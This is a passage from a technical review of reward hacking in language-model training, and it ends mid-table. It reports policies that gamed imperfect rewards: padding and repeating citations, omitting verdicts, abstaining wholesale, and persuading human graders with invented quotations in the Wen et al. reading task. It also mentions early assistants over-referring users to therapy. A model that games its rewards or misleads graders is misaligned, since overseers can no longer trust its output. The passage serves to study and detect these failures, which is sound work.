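Sahoo and Shenk propose several repairs but test none of them. The main one is to add the signed score to the reward with a weight w. Adding a correct verdict to a given text would then raise its reward, but w would have to be large enough for a short correct answer to earn more than a long reply with no verdict. By their figures, a bare "Answer: Yes" has a style reward of about −1.1, while the average in the second half of training was about 1.0, so w has to be more than 2.1.

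This assumes that the model is certain to be right. If its chance is p, the short answer wins only when w(2p − 1) is greater than 2.1, which puts the break-even chance at

p = 1/2 + 2.1/(2w).

With w = 4.2, the model would need a 75% chance of being right. For the untrained model, whose chance is 55.6%, w would have to be about 19, and the style terms would then hardly matter.

They also suggest a fixed penalty of at least 0.5 for leaving out the verdict. This would bring verdicts back but reward a guess as much as a reasoned answer. Two simpler changes would deal with the token limit directly. One is to ask for the verdict first, and the other is to cap the length reward so that it stops growing before the answer reaches the limit. The cap seems safer, because a model that gives its verdict first can't use the reasoning that follows it.

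For citations, they recommend counting only those found in a case-law database. Their own automatic check looked only at form, and all 12 case names it extracted from the trained model's replies to the 84 questions passed, including "Boxx v. Long" five times. (The earlier abstract said that 89.3% of citations were implausible. The later version explains that the average behind this figure gave a zero to every reply without a citation.)

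A model can also raise a reward for authentic citations without applying the law much better. Hu and colleagues trained a legal model on its task scores plus a reward for the share of its statute citations that were authentic. That share rose from 0.54 to 0.93, while the score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat real statutes, which took citations per reply from 3.2 to 12.5. If one of three citations is false, the share is 0.67, but repeating a real one nine more times raises it to 0.92. A plain count of verified citations, as Sahoo and Shenk propose, would be even easier to inflate unless it ignored repeats. When Hu and colleagues instead dropped the citation reward once the task score on a development set stopped improving, and went back to the best checkpoint, the task score reached 0.681 with 4.3 citations per reply.

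Rewarding correct answers can train a model to stop answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with +1 for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten steps, the typical probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got at least 94% of the easy questions right when forced to answer. The collapse didn't happen when the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions. Training on the hard questions had taught the model to abstain on the easy ones too.

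GRPO can also cancel the chosen penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers become rare, answering therefore breaks even with abstaining at a 50% chance of being right, whatever penalty the developer set.

Results with the plain +1, 0, −1 score are mixed. *TruthRL* (2025) used it successfully, while *KARL* (2026) describes an early "abstention trap" with a fixed reward of this kind. Che and colleagues expect problems when answering everything scores below zero on average. The untrained legal model's average was 0.10 with a penalty of 1, just above zero, but −0.70 with a penalty of 3.

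Their alternative is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with separate rewards for correct answers and for accurate confidence. The developer withholds low-confidence answers when the model is in use. In their tests on the smaller model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

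## A disputed case: did training teach models to persuade instead of to be right?

A limit on reply length probably cut off the verdict in the legal run. The dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) centres on a limit on how much the model could read. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward imitates people's judgements. Most of the experiments above used programs or other models to check whether answers had got worse, but Wen and colleagues asked people to grade the answers. They found that after training, people approved more of them although no more were right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later checked the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that, for most of the reading questions, the model had not received enough of the text to work out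 the answer.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy had to pick an option and argue for it. The team trained it with PPO against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies to their own prompts.

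The programming task came from APPS, where each problem has 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with only 0.49 for the full set of tests. The correlation between two evaluators' verdicts was 0.63.

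In the main study, 35 experienced readers judged answers with the passage in front of them and had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained policy, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

### Higher approval, same accuracy

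| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model and hardly improved in the other two runs. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the rise in that column can't come from the trained policy failing on different questions.

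The reading task was hard for the evaluators from the start. Guessing between two options would give an error rate of 50%, so 42.9% is close to chance and 58.5% is worse. Most evaluators seem to have contributed to the increase, not just a few gullible or lazy ones. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of them made more errors on the trained policy's answers, and they spent at least as long on those answers.

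Each of these answers commits to an option or supplies a program, so they are not incomplete in the way the legal model's were. But the reading answers lacked honest support. Wen and colleagues describe arguments that relied on invented quotations or on fragments picked from the passage. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but its evidence was sometimes nonsensical. It might also switch from defending one option to defending the other, whereas the trained policy stuck to its choice.

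The trained policy's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake.

### What the policy could read

Chandna and colleagues, who had planned to build on the study, reran its code for the reading task with the general reward model. Reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, so it wasn't using the passage to choose. The published starting checkpoint already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

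Chandna and colleagues found in the code that training cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, although Llama 2 can take up to 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it was not for about 86% to 88% of examples. It answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full text, though that doesn't directly test its judgement of how much text is enough.

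These figures put a rough ceiling on honest improvement. If 12% of the questions are answerable and the policy guesses the rest, the best it can do is

0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 50% = 56%.

The policy started at about 52%, so it could gain only about four points by being right, though partial clues in the text or in the wording of the options might raise that limit somewhat. If the right answers are split evenly between A and B, always giving the same letter scores 50%, which is about where the original run ended.

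The reward models had even less information, because they saw none of the passage. They received only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, so they couldn't tell an invented quotation from a real one. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the original paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so few readers could have concluded that the reward model saw none of it.

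In the programming task, the code cut off about 35% of the prompts, or roughly 30% by a later check in the same re-examination. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have pushed the policy towards dense code that is harder for people to check. That could explain part of the result, but probably less than in the reading task, because about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete and a program had to pass two real tests to get any reward.

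### Rerunning one setting

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading set-up that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read far longer texts, had the policy reason before choosing, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. In a separate run, they kept the new model and prompts but again gave the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story.

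| Set-up | Policy reads | Reward model reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, Llama 2 | First 482 tokens | No passage | About 52% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Shortened passage | No passage | Little better than chance |
| Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Full passage | Full passage | 49% → 72% |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the missing text had kept the policy from learning to answer. With the full passage, reward and accuracy rose together.

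The middle row is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking had already disappeared there, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls, and accuracy near chance can't fall much further. If reward rose in that run, that would still be reward hacking in the broad sense, and it would resemble the original finding that approval rose without an improvement in correctness.

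The new prompts also repair part of the reward, as well as the task. They describe a checker that marks which quotations match the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust the others. Invented quotations were one of the tricks in the original run. Chandna and colleagues didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever of the two removed the hacking, and that seems fair.

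In the repaired run, the policy now wrote its argument before its choice, so it sometimes ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and accuracy dipped during the first 75 steps. Unlike the legal model, this policy learned to finish. An appendix gives the rise in accuracy as 36% to 70% instead of 49% to 72%. The 36% probably includes unfinished replies counted as wrong, since random guessing on two-option questions would score about 50%.

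### What the re-examination leaves open

The rerun covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a policy with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task, and they did not repeat the human study. Each run with full passages took about three days on eight large graphics processors, and they had a small academic budget. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, and that the effects it reports are probably much too large.

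The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. The first author said that human judges in earlier work had also lacked full information, and that a person with little time can't check every answer against a long article. The team added that popular training software often truncates text, and that the researchers had neither prompted the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

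This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since many real raters judge answers without checking the source. It works less well for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a story has no reason to withhold most of the story from it. The 2024 paper also presents its pipeline as standard practice, and contrasts it with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be exploited, but a set-up can be atypical even if nobody designed it to be exploited.

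The human results are still evidence about the models the team trained. The evaluators had the passage, unlike the reward model, and they still approved many more of the wrong answers. Arguments rewarded by a model that couldn't check them also persuaded people who could, at least within three minutes. But "mislead" suggests that the policy had the right answer and argued for another, and on most of these questions it had no way to determine which answer was right.

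### When the prompt lacks the answer

When a prompt lacks necessary information, reward can rise while accuracy stays the same, even if the reward model never misjudges correctness. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus up to 0.9 for a convincing argument. Every right answer then outranks every wrong one, so no wrong answer is overvalued. If the prompt lacks the text needed to choose between two answers, the policy is right half the time, and its average reward is 0.5 plus the points for its argument. Training can only improve the argument. If it raises those points from 0.2 to 0.8, the average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.3 while accuracy stays at 50%.

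Those two curves may diverge because the task is broken as well as because the reward is faulty. It makes sense to check first whether a capable model can answer from exactly the text that the policy receives, since a developer might otherwise spend weeks repairing a sound reward model. However, missing information explains a failure to improve better than it explains a large fall. For example, the PURE policy that ended well below its starting accuracy had already shown that it could do better.

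In the original reading runs, both the policy and the reward model saw shortened passages, and the rerun restored the full text to both at once. The two omissions would probably have different effects. If only the policy had the full passage, it could find the right answer, but the reward model could hardly reward it for doing so. The policy would still have to guess if only the reward model had the full passage, even though the reward model could then recognise right answers. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy directly on correctness, which is close to the second case if that run also used shortened passages. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong answers that people approved grew much less than in the main runs. So the faulty reward probably caused some of the damage, even if the missing text limited how much a better reward could have helped.

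The policy also had to choose A or B, so it couldn't reply that the text didn't settle the question. Training can discourage such replies even where they are possible. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed for a solution. Standard reinforcement training could reduce how often models declined to answer by more than 80%. Mixing in 10% unanswerable problems during training restored much of this behavior, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

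### The same divergence with complete prompts

The general claim also has support outside the disputed experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times without a reference answer, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became a worse guide to which solutions were right.

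The problems were sound, since the same starting policy reached 77.3% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded correct final answers instead. The judge was the weak point because it solved only 66.7% of the new problems on its own, and the policy soon overtook it.

They then had the policy also play a critic that argues the solution is wrong. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and then held up over many more steps. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch to train the solver, so slower training could explain some of that stability.

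In early runs without a word limit, the critic's critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. The experiment shows a policy learning to convince a weaker model on a sound task, but because no people graded the solutions, it doesn't show whether the wrong ones would also have convinced human readers.

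## What the cases share, and whether tests of the reward model predict the failure

In each case, the signal that training maximised rose or stayed high while another measure of the answers fell or did not change.

| Case | Signal that rose | What fell or stalled | What the answers lacked | Where the fault came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' small reward models | Proxy score | Gold score | Varied; one ignored the riddle | Preference data |
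| DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness run | Helpfulness reward | Codeforces results | Not reported | Preference data |
| PURE, process reward only | Process reward | Verified correct answers | Any solution | Step scoring |
| Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run | Judge's approval, about 90% at the end | Accuracy | Any answer | Judge error |
| Su's factual-question run | GPT-4o's grades | Replies containing the reference answer | The right answer | Judge error |
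| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Rubric score | Stronger judges' rubric score | Parts of the criteria | Judge error |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong judge | Rubric score | Quality judged without the rubric | Accuracy and brevity | Missing criteria |
| Sahoo and Shenk's legal model | Style reward | Right verdicts | A verdict | Style-only reward and a length limit |
| Che and colleagues' abstaining model | Score with 0 for abstaining | Share of easy questions answered | Any answer | Abstention term |
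| Wen and colleagues' reading task | Reward and readers' approval | Accuracy | Honest support | Broken task, and a reward model without the passage |

In nearly every row, a worse kind of answer earned a higher reward than a better one. The abstaining model is an exception. Right answers always earned it the highest reward, but it began by abstaining on hard questions and came to abstain on easy ones too.

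### Omission, padding and speed

Some policies cut their answers down to an opening line or nothing, while others added headings, disclaimers and repeated citations. The form of the reward explains part of this difference. A rubric or a word count rewards each addition, so answers grow, whereas a reward based on the worst step favours stopping early. But the judge in Su's run gave each answer a single overall assessment, and that policy still learned to pad. The legal model's answers were both padded and cut short, probably because the padding pushed the verdict past the length limit.

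The speed varied just as much. The abstaining model stopped answering within ten steps, and the first PURE run collapsed at step 25. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge improved on HealthBench until step 200 and then declined. Su's policy showed almost no change for 400 steps and then jumped. Batch sizes and learning rates differ between these runs, so the step counts are only roughly comparable. Omission can also be slow to appear, since PURE's policy took 270 steps to start failing when it was trained with minimum credit.

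### Equal test scores, opposite results

Several of these runs used a reward model that had done well in tests. Such tests usually measure ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the best answer highest.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

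The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the two reward models' explanations with reference explanations. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, it rejected the reasons behind 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. In one illustration of a correct choice made for the wrong reason, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is clinical. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points is scored as correct in an accuracy test, but a policy can then earn reward with bullet points alone.

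Lai and colleagues then scored reward models by the share of choices that were both correct and soundly explained. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, against 0.37 for plain accuracy. That gap depends heavily on the one policy that collapsed. Among the six other policies whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are 0.90 for the combined score and 0.81 for plain accuracy. Plain accuracy was therefore a fair guide to quality among the successful runs but did not predict the collapse.

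How well a benchmark predicts results also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a new benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers on other tasks. Benchmark scores and performance on those tasks had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers also used 17 reward models for PPO training, where the benchmark scores identified only the weak ones. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers trained poor ones, mainly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The researchers recorded the best checkpoint of each run, so their comparison can't show which reward models would have caused a decline later.

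*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also describes benchmark scores as useful but not always predictive, and gives more weight to how easily a policy can hack the reward model. In its runs, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by producing longer outputs, while output lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### Whose answers are in the test

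Benchmarks mostly contain answers from other models, but during training the reward model scores the policy's own answers. To measure the effect of this difference, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models for one 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They varied the mix of training comparisons between those using the policy's own answers and those from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A larger reward model provided the preferences treated as true.

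| Comparisons using the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first reward model would have scored well above the last in a test on the public dataset, but it was less accurate on the answers it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like this, accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's, were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

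Testing the reward model on the starting policy's answers avoids this mistake. But the number-puzzle experiment showed that a reward model can pass that test and still fail once training changes the answers.

### When a less accurate reward model trains a better policy

An older result suggests that a more accurate reward model can even produce a worse policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained separate reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions. They saved each reward model at many stages of training, so its accuracy varied (from 44% to 70% for completeness, for example), and used the saved versions to train policies with PPO. On all three qualities, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

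The study used T5 policies, the largest with under a billion parameters, and one reward-model architecture. Three other reward models graded the policies, with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. The most accurate training reward models were almost as accurate as the graders (69%, 77% and 70%), so some of the differences between policies could come from grading errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that policies trained with highly accurate reward models overfit, but they didn't test this separately.

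Razin and colleagues offer a better-supported explanation for results of this kind. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the size of a training update also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that scores a policy's three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them correctly but will barely change the policy. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the policy's answers, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound.

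One experiment used the true reward, with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order. This perfectly accurate reward raised true quality more slowly than reward models that made many mistakes. Unlike GRPO, the training algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing by it would have offset some of the squeezing.

However, a less accurate reward model can give better results in a short training run and still be easier to hack. When training with an imperfect reward model ran for long enough, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. Chen and colleagues interrupted training whenever the KL divergence passed a threshold, which may have favoured reward models that brought quick gains.

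### Removing the question or part of the solution

Accuracy tests don't show which parts of the text a score depends on. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined this dependence in reward models that score mathematical solutions. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, scored them, altered the input and scored them again.

Of the deletions, removing the question changed the scores least, and removing everything except the final boxed answer changed them most. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half. Changing the question had a larger effect than removing it. Pairing a solution with another question changed the scores moderately, and putting random numbers into the original question changed them a great deal, especially on GSM8K.

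The researchers also used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics test sets for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with 16 candidates and a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with 8 candidates.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (one answer) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
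| Question removed | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 32.6% |
| Another question in its place | 64.5% | 24.0% |

(For the Qwen policy, the paper prints 64.5% and 64.7% in the last two rows, but those aren't the averages of the scores it lists.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The Qwen results fit this conclusion well, since selecting solutions without the question kept almost all of the three-point gain. But with the Llama policy, removing the question eliminated 3 of the 10 points gained, a substantial share. A worked solution also usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. And a reward model that reacts strongly to changed numbers is clearly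 comparing the solution with the question when the question is present.

The experiment leaves out the most useful comparison for incomplete answers, between a finished solution and an unfinished one. The researchers measured the size of each change in score but not its direction, so their results don't show whether removing a solution's ending raised or lowered its score. The selection test shortened every candidate, so it didn't make this comparison either, though PURE's policies exploited it. A direct test would score the same solution with and without its ending and count how often the cut version scores at least as high.

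### Benchmarks designed to predict overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that predicts what happens under optimisation. They took 14 public reward models for mathematics, used each for best-of-N selection with up to 1,024 answers, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to the proxy reward and to the true one. Their degree of overoptimisation is

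γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve.

The name is slightly misleading because γ measures any gap between the curves, even if the true reward never falls. For example, γ is 1 when the true reward rises steadily but half as fast as the proxy. It still predicted training results well, explaining more than 70% of the variation in accuracy after PPO. But measuring γ for a single reward model takes over 500,000 scored answers, so the team tried 16 designs that need less computation. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained for one of the two policies, with correctness as the true reward.

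| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 without preference training | Right answer must win | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One answer in three styles | Right answer must beat all three | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Right answer must win | 82% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right answer must beat every wrong one | 94% |
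| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average over the nine pairs | 89% |

The design in the first row comes from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could choose correctly based on length or style. Such a test can't reveal a bias towards polished text because it never pairs a polished wrong answer with an equally polished right one.

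The designs that predicted γ best weren't the best at predicting PPO results. A design that explained close to 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation after PPO, while another design explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise using γ to check a benchmark, not as the goal in designing one. They point to the scoring rule as a reason. Suppose there are three right and three wrong answers, and only one of the nine right-wrong pairs is ranked in the wrong order. The strict rule gives this reward model 0, while the average over pairs gives it 8/9. The strict rule suits best-of-N, which returns only the top answer, whereas PPO learns from the whole range of scores. With only 14 reward models, though, the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be chance.

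### Errors among the highest-scored answers

The strict rule is sensitive to mistakes at the top of the ranking, and *Chasing the Tail* argues that these do most of the damage. The argument starts from the same formula that Gans uses, which weights each answer by e^(score/λ). Rank the starting policy's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the reward model assigns the same set of scores but gives some to the wrong answers. If q(u) is the true quality of the answer with score u, the trained policy's average quality is

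∫ q(u)·e^(u/λ) du / ∫ e^(u/λ) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives most of the weight to the top scores. At λ = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores has 63% of the weight and the entire bottom half has less than 1%. The KL divergence depends only on λ, so mistakes in the ranking don't change it.

Consider two reward models that each get 75% of random pairs right. One reverses the order of the better half of the answers, and the other reverses the worse half. The formula gives these average qualities, starting from 0.50 before training:

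| λ | KL divergence | Perfect ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

When the ranking of the better half is reversed, quality rises and then falls almost to where it began, but reversing the worse half gives a final result as good as a perfect ranking does. An accuracy test on random pairs can't distinguish these two rankings.

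The reversals in this example are mild, because an answer from the better half can only swap ranks with another from the same half. In the earlier cases, however, empty replies moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except the worst 1% of answers, which it puts first. It would still order 98% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-300 would return one of those worst answers 95% of the time.

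The researchers tested the idea with rubrics, using GPT-4.1 to write them and to decide which answers were truly better. Rubrics written from the prompt alone picked the better of two answers 66.2% of the time when the answers came from the starting policy, but only 40.3% of the time when they came from a stronger model. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that distinguished them. With four such pairs, accuracy on the stronger model's answers rose to 49.2%. The resulting medical policy won 31.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, up from 21.7%, and in further runs with refined rubrics, performance declined much later.

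Even here, accuracy on the stronger answers didn't perfectly predict how good the trained policy would be. Rubrics refined with a more varied set of excellent answers were slightly less accurate on the stronger answers, at 47.9%, but the medical policy trained with them was better, winning 34.4% of its comparisons.

Shang and colleagues tried a related correction on a larger set of runs. Their version of ranking accuracy does not penalize a mistake that they class as benign, in which all the inferior answers score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the truth. The corrected measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

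Part of the difficulty is that the formula in *Chasing the Tail* describes the best policy for a given reward and penalty, which training may never reach. Shang and colleagues show how training can stop short of it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the untrained model, the model could end up learning only that one with the half-point reward, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some other pairings with a similar imbalance, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The half-point reward ranks every answer correctly, so even a flawless test of its accuracy could not have predicted which policies would learn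 to follow only one instruction.

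## How to detect the divergence

Even a flawless test of the reward model can't guarantee a good policy, so developers also have to check the policy while it trains. They can log several measures at every checkpoint, compare the rewards of right and wrong answers, test any drop in accuracy on the same questions, and read the failures that earned high rewards.

### Step 1: Log more than the mean reward

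Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To notice this early, a developer needs at least these measures:

- the mean proxy reward on training prompts and on held-out prompts
- an independent grader's score for the held-out answers
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the average length of the answers and the share that hit the length limit
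- the share of complete answers, meaning those with the final result, required parts or verdict that the task asks for

Length and truncation take almost no compute to measure, so a developer can log them at every step, but held-out grading takes more. Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to a fixed set of 300 held-out prompts every 25 steps. That interval suited their runs, but with the same interval, the abstaining model would have stopped answering before its first check.

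The combination of rises and falls suggests where to look first:

| Proxy reward | Independent score | Other measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up on training and held-out prompts | Up | Length and completeness steady | Real improvement so far |
| Up on training prompts only | Flat | Any | Memorised answers to the training prompts |
| Up on both | Flat or down | Length and completeness down | Answers that stop early |
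| Up on both | Flat or down | Length or truncation up | Padding, or answers that run out of room |
| Up on both | Flat from the start | Completeness steady | Truncated inputs, or a reward unrelated to the task |
| Flat or down on held-out prompts | Down | KL divergence up | Forgetting, unstable training or a software fault |

KL divergence is most useful for choosing which checkpoints to read, since a sudden jump often means the model has started giving a different kind of answer.

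Truncation and repetition rates can reveal a fault that holds accuracy back without making it fall. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model's probabilities for each word act as the reward. In one run, the training loss settled as smoothly as in a successful run, and accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. But 99.4% of the answers hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. When the researchers excluded truncated answers from the updates, average accuracy on four tests ended at 13.2% instead of 10.2%.

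The total reward can also rise when only some of its components improve. The medical search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) at first earned one reward for correct answers and another for the right format. The format score climbed steadily while the correctness score fluctuated without a clear trend, so the sum alone would have suggested progress. Both scores rose once the agent earned the format reward only when its answer was correct.

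Different kinds of prompt also need separate reward curves. Early policies at Anthropic often told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed displeasure. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) plotted rewards for harmful and ordinary requests separately. The policy's scores on harmful requests lay at the upper end of the range the reward model had given its comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests lay well within that range. The team concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

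The logged mean reward may leave out some answers. Some training software discards every group in which all answers earn the same reward, because such groups have zero advantage, and computes the mean from the rest. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) reports runs where this filtered mean stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 for all 40 steps. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the policy always gets 20 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its true mean reward is 0.40. If those numbers change to 60, 10 and 30, the true mean rises to 0.75, but the filtered mean is 0.50 both times. Developers should therefore log the mean reward before filtering.

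### An independent grader

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take an answer and return a score. They also share flaws, such as a bias toward longer or more confident answers, or toward good style over good content.

Agreement between two graders is weak evidence that either is accurate. Gehrmann had several models judge whether a news article supported a summary of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters did (73%). Yet both matched the human labels less well than an older model trained specifically for this task.

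A narrow metric can be a better check than a large general model. On hard pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann warns against using such a metric as the reward, because of Goodhart's law. The safest independent graders, such as software tests or a search for the reference answer, work differently from the reward.

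### Step 2: Compare right answers with wrong ones

The mean reward rises both when right answers become more common and when highly rated wrong answers do. To distinguish these, a developer can compute the mean reward of right answers and of wrong answers separately, then check how often the top-scored answer is right. In the three-answer example, where A is right, B is short and wrong, and C is fluent and unfinished, the results are:

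| Stage | Accuracy | Mean reward of right answers minus wrong ones | Top-scored of 4 is right | Top-scored of 16 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
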